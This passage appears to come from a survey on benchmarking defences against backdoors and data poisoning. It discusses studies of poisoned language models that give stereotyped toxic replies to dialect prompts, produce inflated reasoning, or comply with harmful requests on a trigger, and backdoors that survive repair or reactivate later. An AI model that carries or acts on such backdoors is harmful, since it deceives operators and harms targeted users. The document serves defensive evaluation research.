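The tail measure is useful because the worst-class loss doesn't show how far the damage spreads. Suppose one repair lowers accuracy by 30 points on one of ten classes and leaves the rest unchanged, while another lowers it by 30, 28, 26 and 24 points on four classes. The worst-class loss is 30 in both cases, but the tail loss, averaged over the two worst-hit classes, is 15 in the first and 29 in the second.

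These are some of the results on CIFAR-100, averaged over the repair runs:

| Trigger and repair method | ASR after repair | Change in overall accuracy | Tail loss | Worst-class loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varies by image, D3 | 0.05% | +0.72 | 11.1 | 25.0 |
| Varies by image, pruning then fine-tuning | 8.35% | +5.17 | 3.6 | 9.7 |
| Fixed patch, fine-tuning | 1.81% | −0.58 | 7.1 | 13.7 |
| Fixed patch, adversarial neuron pruning | 5.73% | −1.91 | 12.4 | 52.0 |
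| Warped image, adversarial neuron pruning | 2.27% | +2.20 | 4.3 | 16.7 |

The 52-point loss fell on the attacker's target class in all three runs. But in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair method, the target was never the worst-affected class, so checking only that class would usually miss the largest loss. In the D3 example, the target class lost one point. Different repair methods also tend to damage different classes. When Song and colleagues compared the worst-hit classes of two methods at a time, the median overlap was 0.22, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. Benchmark designers therefore can't list the vulnerable classes in advance and have to publish the loss for every class.

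Some of these losses are probably due to chance, because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. Suppose a repair changes whether the model is right on 20% of the images in every class, with gains and losses equally likely. The standard deviation of each class's change is then about 4.5 points. With 100 classes, the worst one would lose about 11 points by chance, and the tail loss would be about 6. The table's figures for plain fine-tuning are close to these, but losses of 25 and 52 points are far larger. One way to correct for this is to pick the worst classes using half of the test images and measure their losses on the other half.

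The comparison with the model before repair also doesn't show what caused a loss. Song and colleagues used one backdoored model for each setting and had no unpoisoned model to repair. Repairing an unpoisoned control model the same way would show whether the method damages those classes even without a backdoor to remove.

### Losses in groups that cut across classes

Checking accuracy class by class can still miss harm to a group of people whose examples are spread over several classes. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) measures worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the group for which the model does worst. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy was 54.8%, 40.5% and 34.8% in three scenarios. Overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, and ASR never exceeded 0.3%, so the two usual metrics would have made the scenarios look the same.

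An attacker can also target a group directly. *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) describes a test in which researchers flipped lung-cancer labels for patients of only one sex. As the share of flipped labels rose, a measure of the gap between the sexes climbed close to 1, where 0 means no gap. After the researchers processed the scans to remove information about sex, the gap never exceeded 0.046.

A small gap between groups may only mean that the errors have spread to both, as in Ceccon and colleagues' employment data, so each group's accuracy is needed too.

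### Poison tied to a dialect

With language models, the group at risk may be identifiable only by how its members write. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) studied this problem using African American Vernacular English (AAVE) in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* They added a small number of AAVE prompts, paired with toxic replies based on racial stereotypes, to ordinary instruction data. They then fine-tuned two Llama 3.2 chat models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and tested them on AAVE prompts and the same prompts translated into Standard American English (SAE).

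The table gives the toxicity of the replies according to an automatic classifier, apparently on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Poisoned examples, clean examples | 1B, AAVE | 1B, SAE | 3B, AAVE | 3B, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, about 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| 40, about 4,000 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 200, about 4,000 | 23.8 | 11.5 | 35.1 | 4.5 |
| 50, 15,000 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 16.6 | 0.4 |
| 100, 15,000 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
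| 200, 15,000 | 66.1 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

An average over all users could easily hide this kind of harm. If 5% of prompts were in AAVE, 50 poisoned examples would raise the 3B model's average toxicity from 1.0 to 1.2, even though they tripled its toxicity on AAVE prompts.

Abbas and colleagues conclude that the poison mostly affects AAVE prompts and that larger models are more susceptible. The first conclusion fits most of the table, although 200 poisoned examples also raised the 1B model's toxicity on SAE prompts from 0.3 to 11.5. The results don't support the second, because the 3B model was more toxic than the 1B model on AAVE prompts at only three of the six poisoning levels they tested. At the highest dose in the larger dataset, the 3B model scored 2.4, below its unpoisoned score of 5.3.

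Results this variable need repeated training runs, and Abbas and colleagues report none. They also give no unpoisoned result for the dataset with 15,000 clean examples. To show that the dialect matters, they would also have needed to train models on the same toxic replies with the prompts written in SAE. If those models became toxic mainly on SAE prompts, that would suggest models copy the tone that goes with any familiar style of prompt. The original attack would still harm AAVE speakers, but it would be little evidence that models are especially easy to turn against them.

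Toxicity classifiers detect offensive wording, so a politely worded stereotype can score close to zero. Abbas and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o check the replies for ten stereotypes. It found them in 72% of the 3B model's replies when 200 of about 4,000 training examples were poisoned. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the rate was 34% with only four poisoned examples and 42% with 200, while for Mistral-7B it was 36% in both cases.

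A fiftyfold increase in poison therefore made little difference for those two models. Four examples may have been enough for nearly the full effect, or GPT-4o may have flagged about a third of replies regardless of the poison. Its instructions included the user's prompt, so it could have been reacting to the prompt's dialect. Rating the unpoisoned models' replies would help separate these explanations, as would showing GPT-4o the same reply with the prompt in each dialect.

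### Correct answers with altered reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the operator pays for every token. An attacker can plant a backdoor that makes those steps much longer while leaving the answers correct. Accuracy tests can't detect this, and attack success rate detects it only if the tester has defined the target behaviour in terms of length.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BadThink*, use two measures of length:

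- ASR is the share of problems on which the poisoned model's reasoning with the trigger is more than twice as long as a clean model's reasoning on the same problem.
- The reasoning inflation ratio is the average, over all problems, of the triggered length divided by the clean length.

Elsewhere they describe the threshold as twice the clean model's median length, which is a worse choice because a response to a hard problem can be that long without any trigger.

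Tests of the attack covered six models and two sets of maths problems. The attack success rate was at least 94% in the main tests, and reasoning became 7 to 64 times longer. On a 32-billion-parameter model, a typical request grew from about 300 tokens to about 10,000, took 3 to 5 minutes instead of 5 to 10 seconds, and used about 26 times as much energy.

The evidence that answers stayed correct is weaker. In 11 of the 24 main results, accuracy with the trigger differed from the clean model's by more than 10%, all on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. The largest difference was 86%. The signs of the published figures don't seem to match the formula, so it's unclear whether accuracy rose or fell. Each test used only 15 problems, and the researchers removed outliers after seeing the runs. Even without that selection, 15 successes out of 15 are consistent with a true attack success rate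 of 80%.

Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *BadReasoner*, have better controls. They fine-tuned each model once on poisoned data and once on the clean versions of the same examples, then tested both with and without the trigger. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on school maths problems, with the stronger of two triggers:

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens, plain | Tokens, triggered | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, triggered |
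|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 150 | 130 | 64% | 61% |
| Poisoned | 135 | 458 | 66% | 80% |

The trigger more than tripled the poisoned model's output and raised its accuracy. Across five models, three datasets and two trigger strengths, the poisoned model's accuracy on triggered prompts was never more than 3 points below its control's. An operator who monitored only accuracy would often have seen an improvement. The main experiments favored the attacker, since 200 of the 300 training examples were poisoned.

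Accuracy rose, so some of the extra reasoning was useful. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) suggests a way to separate useful steps from useless ones, by finding how much reasoning a model needs before it first reaches the correct answer and examining what happens after that point. The study shows that models overthink even when nobody has attacked them, so long reasoning alone isn't evidence of poisoning.

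A benchmark should report total tokens as well as the inflation ratio. Suppose a clean model uses 100 tokens on an easy problem and 1,000 on a hard one, and the trigger raises the first to 5,000 and leaves the second unchanged. The average of the two ratios is 25.5, but total tokens rise only about 5.5-fold. The report should also state the maximum output length and how many responses reached it, because a low limit understates the inflation and can turn correct answers into unfinished ones.

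Some attacks shorten responses instead of lengthening them. The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes backdoors that make a model skip its reasoning and answer at once, which saves tokens but often makes the answers less reliable. A test that counts only responses of doubled length would give such a backdoor an ASR of zero, so it makes sense to count responses below half the clean length too. Other attacks in the survey insert false steps without changing the length much, so someone has to check the steps themselves, including the actions an agent takes before reaching a result.

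### Backdoors that return after repair

An ASR near zero after repair shows that the trigger doesn't work at the moment, but not that the model has lost what it learned. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested this by briefly retraining repaired image classifiers on 1,000 images, very few of them poisoned. The tests below used five poisoned images for the patch trigger and one for the blended trigger, a faint noise pattern over the whole image.

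| Model | Patch ASR, before and after retraining | Blended ASR, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.6%, 0.2% | 0.9%, 8.1% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 4.2%, 100% | 0.3%, 54.9% |
| FT-SAM (fine-tuning) | 2.1%, 100% | 2.0%, 78.9% |
| FST (fine-tuning) | 0.8%, 100% | 0.8%, 99.9% |
| Exact purification | 0.9%, 1.1% | 3.4%, 4.9% |

All five models looked safe before the retraining, but afterwards only the never-poisoned model and the one repaired by exact purification still did. Exact purification trains the model on correctly labeled images that contain the real trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do this, but the result shows that a repair can last.

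The test needs a never-poisoned model for comparison, because enough poisoned images would teach any model the backdoor. Min and colleagues therefore kept the number low, and warn that as few as ten patch images would have raised a clean model's ASR considerably. Even the single blended image raised it to 8.1%, so about 71 points of FT-SAM's recovery (78.9 minus 8.1) reflect the old backdoor.

They also measured how far a repair had moved the model from its backdoored state, by mixing the repaired and backdoored weights in different proportions and testing the ASR of each mixture. For most repair methods, ASR passed 20% once the backdoored weights made up somewhat more than half of the mixture. With exact purification, ASR stayed low until the backdoored weights made up over 80%. A benchmark already has both sets of weights, so this check needs no further training.

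Repairs may be just as superficial in larger models. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, compared weights before and after repair in models that handle images and text. By their measure, four existing repair methods left at least 93% of the backdoor-specific part of the weight changes in place. Their own method left at most 17%, but it works by removing exactly what that measure counts, so the low figure doesn't show that the backdoor would not return. Retraining the repaired models alongside a never-poisoned one would test more directly whether it does.

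*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that recognising a trigger and acting on it are separable, so an agent may stop performing the attacker's action but still recognise the trigger. In 115 experiments, fine-tuning that installed a harmless backdoor to displace the unknown one removed only about 56% of the original backdoors. Unlearning the harmless backdoor then removed almost all of the rest.

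Attackers can also design a backdoor to stay inactive at first. The one in *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) had an attack success rate of at most 0.6% until later fine-tuning reactivated it, and the one in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) becomes active when the developer makes the model unlearn certain training examples. A model that passed its tests therefore needs retesting after every update.

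A recovery test can cover both ordinary updates and deliberate reactivation:

1. Start with the repaired model and a control model that has been through the same repair.
2. Retrain copies of both on the same small dataset with no poisoned examples, then with one, two, five and ten. The copies with none show whether ordinary training is enough to bring the backdoor back.
3. Measure ASR after each pass through the data, using several random seeds.
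4. Report the difference between the two models at each dose, and ignore doses at which the control has learned the backdoor too.

### What to report for each kind of harm

The measures below belong next to ASR, false trigger rate and clean accuracy.

| Harm | Measure that reveals it | Control it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Repair damages a few classes | Loss for every class, worst-class loss and tail loss | The model before repair, and an unpoisoned model after the same repair |
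| Poison or a defence harms one group | Accuracy or toxicity for each group, and the gap between groups | An unpoisoned model tested on the same groups |
| Poison is tied to a dialect | Scores on the same prompts in both dialects | An unpoisoned model, and one with the same poison in the other dialect |
| Replies are polite but stereotyped | Share of replies with stereotypes | The same judge's ratings of an unpoisoned model |
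| Reasoning becomes longer or disappears | Length ratio in both directions, total tokens, time and accuracy | A cleanly trained model, with and without the trigger |
| Steps or actions change but the answer doesn't | Errors in the steps, and unneeded or harmful actions | A cleanly trained model on the same tasks |
| A backdoor returns after repair | ASR after clean retraining and after small doses of poison | A never-poisoned model with the same repair and retraining |

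## Comparing defences fairly

Resetting a model's weights removes any backdoor, as Lukas and Kerschbaum point out, but also erases everything the model has learned. Real defences also sacrifice some of the model's performance. A benchmark has to count that loss against each defence, and it has to test them all on the same poisoned data with the same tuning effort.

### Where a defence acts and what it costs

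| Where it acts | What it does | What to charge it for |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removes, relabels or cleans suspicious examples | Clean examples removed, poison missed, retraining |
| Training method | Limits what suspicious examples can teach the model | Accuracy lost, slower training |
| Trained model | Fine-tunes, prunes or edits the weights | Accuracy lost, overall and in the worst class, and backdoors that return after more training |
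| Inputs | Blocks or alters suspicious requests while people use the model | Ordinary requests blocked, delay on every request |

The last row is easy to undercount. If a screen blocks 5% of ordinary requests and the tester computes clean accuracy only on the rest, the score won't reflect the blocked requests, which should count as errors.

Any of the four may also need trusted examples. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) lists defences that need 100, 1,000 or 10,000 verified clean images. It also cites evidence that five such defences failed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. One of them did worse than guessing when a single image among 100 was bad. A benchmark should therefore record how many trusted examples each defence used, and repeat some runs with a few of those examples poisoned.

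### What 183 papers measured

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences. About 60% of the defences acted on the trained model and 33% acted during training, while very few cleaned the data before training. More than 73% of the papers used CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Most papers tested defences against one to five attacks, and the newest of the five most popular attacks dated from 2021.

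The papers also reported different metrics. About 65% of those at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences reported ASR, but only 48% and 39%, respectively, reported clean accuracy. Roughly 5% reported running time. Most papers did not show how the defence affected a model without a backdoor.

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, with 16 defences, five attacks, four network designs and three image datasets. On MNIST and CIFAR-100, the defences PDB and NAD gave the best balance of low ASR and high accuracy. On ImageNet, PDB didn't finish within ten hours and NAD badly damaged accuracy. Only Meta-Sift, which selects a clean subset of the data, worked there. It brought ASR to 1% or less and kept accuracy between 66% and 80%. On CIFAR-100, however, Meta-Sift left models with an average accuracy of about 12%, so a developer who chose a defence using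 only one of these two datasets would have chosen badly for the other.

The averages appear to cover only the runs that finished. A benchmark should count crashes and timeouts as failures, because otherwise a defence can improve its average by failing to finish the hardest cases.

The study also introduces a consistency score, which measures how far a defence's ASR on each dataset strays from its average across datasets. PDB and two other defences scored close to the ideal of zero, but the other two had almost no accuracy left on ImageNet. A defence that never stopped any attack would also do well, so the score means little without the ASR and accuracy.

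### Tuning, repeated runs and runs without poison

Abad and colleagues recommend that if a new defence runs with its default settings, its rivals should too, and that if one defence is tuned, the others should be tuned with the same effort. They used defaults throughout their own experiments. This is realistic, because a defender doesn't know which attack to tune for, but it favours defences whose developers happened to work with similar data. Abad and colleagues accept that using defaults probably made several defences look worse than they are.

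Lukas and Kerschbaum had earlier found a way to tune a defence without using the real backdoor. The defender uses trusted data to plant a known backdoor in their own copy of the model, tries a grid of settings against it, and uses the best ones in the real test. Lukas and Kerschbaum ran a separate search for each dataset, network design and amount of trusted data. The settings may still suit the known backdoor better than the real one. A benchmark could report results with default settings and again after a fixed number of tuning trials.

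The guidelines also include repeating runs and reporting the average and spread. In one setting, Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times. Clean accuracy barely changed between runs for most defences, but ASR varied widely for more than half.

They also recommend running every defence with no attack present. On CIFAR-100 without poison, average accuracy ranged from 3.6% to 82.4% depending on the defence. Most developers who install a defence probably have no backdoor to remove, so the only effect they see is the lost accuracy.

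### Why removal counts belong beside attack success

SAGE is a filter that needs only 22 verified images on CIFAR-10, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two known to be poisoned. It compares every training image x with these and computes

score(x) = Σ w_j × g_j ÷ Σ w_j, with w_j = exp(τ × similarity of x and j),

where g_j is 1 if verified image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ sets how strongly the closest images dominate. SAGE removes x if the score is at least 0.5.

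Han and colleagues tested it on several attacks that don't change labels. These are the results for gradient matching, which tries to make a model misclassify one chosen image. In this test, 500 of the 50,000 images were poisoned. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

| Defence | ASR | Clean accuracy | Images removed | Poisoned images caught | Clean images removed | Share of removals that were clean |
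|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 94.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 | n/a |
| SAGE | 5% | 89.9% | 897 | 480 | 417 | 46% |
| EPIC | 5% | 87.9% | 20,174 | 60 | 20,115 | 99.7% |
| Deep k-NN | 10% | 90.1% | 225 | 39 | 186 | 83% |
| Meta-Sift | 40% | 89.5% | 1,000 | 51 | 949 | 95% |

SAGE and EPIC tied on ASR, but EPIC discarded two fifths of the dataset. It also caught fewer poisoned images than the roughly 200 expected from removing the same number of images at random.

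Han and colleagues call the last column the false-positive rate, but that term usually means the share of clean examples that a filter removes, which is 0.8% for SAGE and 41% for EPIC. Both measures are useful, and publishing the raw counts lets readers calculate either.

Deep k-NN removed less than half a percent of the images, yet accuracy fell by almost five points. Removing so few images is unlikely to cause such a large drop, so the retraining may have differed in some other way from the undefended run. Such a difference could also explain part of the fall in ASR, especially as Deep k-NN left 92% of the poison in place. The missing control is a model retrained in the same way after removing the same number of images at random.

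The ASR figures are also coarse because each comes from 20 trials. A figure of 5% means one success and has a Wilson interval of about 1% to 24%.

SAGE's 22 verified images may take more work to obtain than it seems. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisoned images of this kind. If 1% of the data is poisoned and inspectors catch 14% of the poisoned images they see, they would have to check about 1,400 random images to find two. An organisation already investigating an attack might find them much faster.

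### One score, or a fixed limit on lost accuracy

BackdoorBench, a benchmark from 2022, compares attacks and defences on image classifiers under standard settings. Researchers who use it often combine ASR and clean accuracy in a defence effectiveness rating (DER):

DER = (max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, loss of accuracy) + 1) ÷ 2

Both changes are fractions between 0 and 1. A perfect defence against a perfect attack scores 1, and a defence that does nothing scores 0.5. BackdoorBench also measures robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their true class. The same formula works with the gain in robust accuracy in place of the fall in ASR. This version is stricter, because a repaired model may stop choosing the attacker's class and still get the answer wrong.

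The rating gives a point of accuracy the same weight as a point of ASR, which few users would accept. Applying it to SAGE and three rival defences against a backdoor attack called Narcissus shows the effect. Before any defence, the attack had an ASR of 91.2% and clean accuracy was 95.2%.

| Defence | ASR | Clean accuracy | Accuracy lost, in points | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 4.3% | 90.2% | 5.0 | 0.91 |
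| Confusion training | 9.9% | 91.5% | 3.7 | 0.89 |
| SAGE | 13.1% | 92.8% | 2.4 | 0.88 |
| FLARE | 4.5% | 53.6% | 41.6 | 0.73 |

FLARE makes the classifier wrong almost half the time and still scores far above a defence that does nothing.

In 2023 Lukas and Kerschbaum proposed fixing the largest acceptable loss of accuracy first, then comparing the lowest ASR that each defence reaches within that limit. They set the limit at two points, and knew of no earlier paper on backdoor defences that had specified one. They measured ASR and accuracy at regular intervals during each repair, stopped when the loss of accuracy reached the limit, and counted a model as repaired if its ASR was 5% or less.

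All four defences in the table fail by that rule. SAGE wins with a limit of three points, confusion training with four, and activation clustering with five. Because the winner depends on the limit, benchmarks should publish the whole curve of ASR against accuracy and let readers apply their own limit. Real defenders can't see this curve because they don't have the trigger, so the ASR at the point where the defence would stop by itself is also worth reporting.

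The amount of trusted data matters just as much. Lukas and Kerschbaum compared their own repair method with weight decay, a simple form of fine-tuning that penalises large weights. With trusted images equal to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, their method left an ASR of at most 4% on all six attacks, against 6% to 64% for weight decay. With 1% on ImageNet, neither method repaired every model, and weight decay did better on two of the attacks. With 2.5%, their method reduced the ASR to 5% or less on all six. Each figure comes from a single run.

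### Several attacks at once

Nearly all of these tests plant one backdoor at a time, although a dataset scraped from the web could contain poison from several attackers. Alex and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 with seven attacks at once, and a dataset of German traffic signs with six. The models learned all the backdoors with little loss of clean accuracy. With existing defences, the average attack success rate was still 64.5% on CIFAR-10 and 84.3% on the traffic signs.

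Some defences look for classes that differ from the rest, so they fail when attackers have targeted most of the classes. Neural Cleanse, for example, finds the smallest change to images that would make the model assign them to each class, and flags a class if its change is unusually small compared with the others.

One attack can also make another more effective. A backdoor triggered by a single pixel had an ASR of 1% on the traffic signs when used alone, and over 90% when combined with the other attacks. Alex and colleagues suspect that another attack had made the network sensitive to the same corner of the image. A benchmark therefore needs results for each attack alone as well as for the mixture.

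BaDLoss, the paper's own defence, records how the loss on each training image changes over 30 passes through the data, then discards the 40% of images whose curves look least like those of 250 trusted ones. The average attack success rate fell to 8.0% on CIFAR-10 and 10.3% on the traffic signs. But only about 8% of the CIFAR-10 images were poisoned, so at least four fifths of the discarded images were clean. Spectral Signatures, one of the defences it was compared with, discards 15%. The comparison would have been fairer if both had been allowed to discard the same share of images.

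BaDLoss's drawbacks are clearer with one attack at a time. On CIFAR-10, it had the lowest average ASR (4.0%), but its clean accuracy averaged 85.1%, compared with 91.9% for undefended models. On the traffic signs, its ASR averaged 32.7%, while Neural Cleanse reached 9.7% with higher accuracy. BaDLoss is better against several attacks at once but often worse against a single attack, and developers rarely know which they face.

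### Cleaning preference data

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference pairs. Some use a language model or a set of reward models to judge whether the label looks right, and others use rules of thumb based on features such as the complexity of the prompt. They cleaned four public datasets, trained Llama-3-8B on each version with DPO, and scored its responses with a reward model that was not used in the cleaning.

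The best method by that measure had six public reward models vote on each pair, then removed every pair that most of them flagged as mislabelled. The table compares the average rewards from this method with those from flipping the labels of the same pairs.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Remove | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
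| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Flipping the flagged pairs did worse than no cleaning on three of the four datasets. Yeh and Li read 50 of these pairs and found that many had vague or empty prompts, so neither response was worth learning from. Others had already been labelled correctly. Removal is also the more cautious choice in a poisoning test, because wrongly removing a pair loses one example, while wrongly flipping it adds an error.

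Voting and removal mostly kept their advantage with other training methods, raising the average reward in 30 of 32 combinations of eight algorithms and four datasets. In one of the two exceptions, however, the average reward fell sharply, from 6.92 to 4.31.

The comparison favoured a few methods, for which Yeh and Li tried removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the pairs and reported the best result. The vote still won, although it had no removal rate to choose. One of the favoured methods scored 5.81 on HelpSteer2 at 10% and 6.75 at 30%, so the choice of rate decided whether it beat no cleaning.

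The ranking also depends on the judge. Yeh and Li had GPT-4o compare responses from each cleaned model with those from the uncleaned one, and measured the share of wins and ties. On this measure, the vote came first on only one dataset. With 200 comparisons per result, many of the gaps are within the margin of error. Because ties count as successes, a model compared with an identical copy of itself would score above 50%, so a score of 55% may not be an improvement.

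These datasets contained only their natural errors, and nobody knows which pairs were wrong. Yeh and Li therefore couldn't measure how many bad pairs each method caught or how many good ones it removed. A benchmark can measure both if it injects its own corruption and records every altered pair. The corruption should include a bias that public reward models share, such as favouring responses that agree with the user, because a vote among those models would probably not remove the pairs it affects.

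### Defences for language models

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for backdoors in models that generate text. Its eight attacks poison training data, edit weights, steer the model's internal states or tamper with the reasoning examples in a prompt. More than 200 experiments cover six model architectures and seven scenarios.

The defence tests are much narrower, covering five data-poisoning attacks on one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. The two target behaviours are refusing an ordinary request and complying with a harmful one. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) from the 2025 revision.

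| Defence | Unwanted refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.1% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Quantisation (storing weights less precisely) | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Pruning | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| Changed decoding settings | 18.1% | 83.6% |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42.2% |
| CROW | 4.7% | 85.6% |

CleanGen replaces suspicious words as the model writes, and CROW fine-tunes the model to keep its internal states consistent. A seventh defence, which uses a language model to spot suspicious prompts, had trouble detecting the refusal backdoor.

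The 96.1% in the first row looks like a mistake. It and the five results behind it exactly match those the study reports for a different target, misclassifying sentiment. The main results for harmful compliance on this model average 84.2%. The lower figure also fits Li and colleagues' remark that CROW and fine-tuning sometimes raised ASR, which never happens if the higher baselines are right. With 84.2% as the baseline, every defence except CleanGen changed the average by less than two points.

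CleanGen's ASR of 42.2% may also understate how well it worked. The poisoned models complied with 33.3% of harmful requests even without the trigger, so a defence that disabled the trigger but changed nothing else would leave ASR at about that level. The study doesn't give the rate without the trigger after each defence, which would show how much of the 42.2% was due to the trigger.

Perplexity is the only measure of the defences' side effects in these results. It rose from 7.7 to 11.9 with pruning in the refusal tests and hardly changed with the other defences. Readers can't tell from perplexity whether a defended model answers questions less accurately, refuses more ordinary requests or takes longer to respond.

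### Attackers who adapt to the defence

All the results so far come from attackers who prepared their poison without considering the defence. Abad and colleagues recommend always testing against an attacker who knows the defence. They write in the introduction to their review that researchers almost never do this, but they counted such an attacker in about 58% of the papers (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). Some of those papers may have made only a single weak attempt, so the share with a serious test is probably lower.

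Lukas and Kerschbaum attacked their own repair method. With trusted data equal to 5% of the training set, the method had reduced the six ordinary attacks to an ASR of 3% or less. They then designed an attack that spreads the trigger over several separate patterns, and its ASR stayed at 35% or more within the two-point limit. The repair had weakened each pattern without fully removing it, so the patterns still worked in combination. This attack was easy to detect, however. A second attack kept an ASR of at least 75% and was harder to detect, but it requires the attacker to control the training process as well as the data.

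Neither SAGE nor BaDLoss has been tested this way. Han and colleagues think the most serious threat to SAGE is an attacker who makes the poisoned images differ from one another, so that two verified ones reveal little about the rest. Alex and colleagues expect that an attacker could design poisoned images with loss curves like those of clean images. Until someone tests these attacks, the low ASRs of both defences apply only to attackers who don't know about them.

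A benchmark can set rules for adaptive attacks by giving the attacker the defence's code and a fixed amount of compute, while keeping the trusted examples and random seeds secret. The report should show the attack success rate before and after the attacker adapts to the defence.

### What a certificate guarantees

Certified robustness means proving that no poison within a stated budget can change the model's prediction on a particular input, so evaluators don't have to search for the strongest attack.

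The simplest version uses voting. The developer sorts the training examples into 100 separate parts, using a rule that looks at each example alone, and trains one model on each part. Adding or removing one example affects one part, so it can change at most one vote and shrink the winner's lead by at most two. If the winning label has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the prediction is safe from r such changes whenever

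2 × r < n₁ − n₂.

If the vote is 70 to 20, an attacker cannot alter the outcome with 24 changes, whatever the examples contain. However, each model learns from only a hundredth of the data.

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, certify against small changes to the training images instead. They add random noise to every image, clean it up with an image-generating model, train a classifier on the result, and repeat this many times. If the classifiers nearly all agree despite heavy noise, a much smaller change chosen by an attacker can't overturn the vote. The prediction is safe within a distance of

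σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the amount of noise, p is a cautious estimate of the share of classifiers that agree, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, the distance is 0.58. Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 small classifiers for this, which took 1.7 days on one graphics processor. Clean accuracy ranged from 92% with little noise to 58% with a lot.

The guarantee holds only with high probability, and it assumes that the attacker does not change the labels. It also applies to each test input separately, and a wrong prediction can be certified too. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model gets right and whose predictions are certified at a given distance.

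The distance adds up the changes to all the training images, so the budget is very small. Altering a single CIFAR-10 image as far as the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues allows already produces a distance of at least 1.7. With σ = 0.1, even 10,000 classifiers in complete agreement could certify a distance of only about 0.3.

In tests, the same defence resisted attacks far better than its certificate guarantees. With σ = 0.1, it cut the ASR of the Bullseye Polytope attack from 100% to 4% or less when the attacker knew the pretrained network, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. When the victim trained a network from scratch, the ASR of the attacks Hong and colleagues tried fell to between 2% and 16%. They also found that a single trained classifier can be enough in practice, but it has no certificate because the proof applies only to the vote among classifiers.

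Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a defence's worst-case accuracy within a given poison budget, and accuracy under tested attacks is an upper bound, because a stronger attack may exist. A benchmark can plot both against the same poison budget if the attacks are run on the certified model.

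## Testing detectors when only the trained model is available

Most of the defences compared so far used the training data or a set of trusted examples. Someone who downloads a model or buys one from a contractor often has to decide whether it contains a backdoor using only the weights and perhaps a handful of clean examples. A detector for this job takes a whole model as input and returns a probability that the model is poisoned. To test one, a benchmark needs many trained models, some clean and some poisoned.

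### How TrojAI tested detectors

The main example is TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. ("Trojan" is the programme's word for a backdoor.) The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes more than 20 rounds of competition. NIST and its partners built 19,264 models for them, about half with backdoors. The models ranged from image classifiers and malware detectors to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

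Each detection round normally had three sets of models, including a training set and a test set. NIST published the training set with labels so that teams could build their detectors, but kept the test set hidden. Teams submitted their detectors as software packages, and NIST ran them on its own machines with no network access, then posted the scores on a public leaderboard. If NIST had released the test models, a team could have examined them by hand, and its score would partly have measured that manual work.

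Teams could submit again after about 12 hours. A team that keeps adjusting and resubmitting a detector can gradually fit it to the test models without seeing them, so most rounds also had a hidden holdout set to check for this. NIST also published fewer training models over the years. It released 1,000 in the first round, but only one clean model and one poisoned model in some later rounds.

### Ranking models well while being confidently wrong

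TrojAI initially scored detectors by cross-entropy. If a detector gives a probability p that a model is poisoned, the penalty is −ln(p) for a poisoned model and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one, and the score is the average penalty. A detector that always gives 50% scores 0.69. The target in early rounds was half that, 0.345.

The other main measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of poisoned models caught against the share of clean models wrongly flagged as the flagging threshold varies. The AUC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

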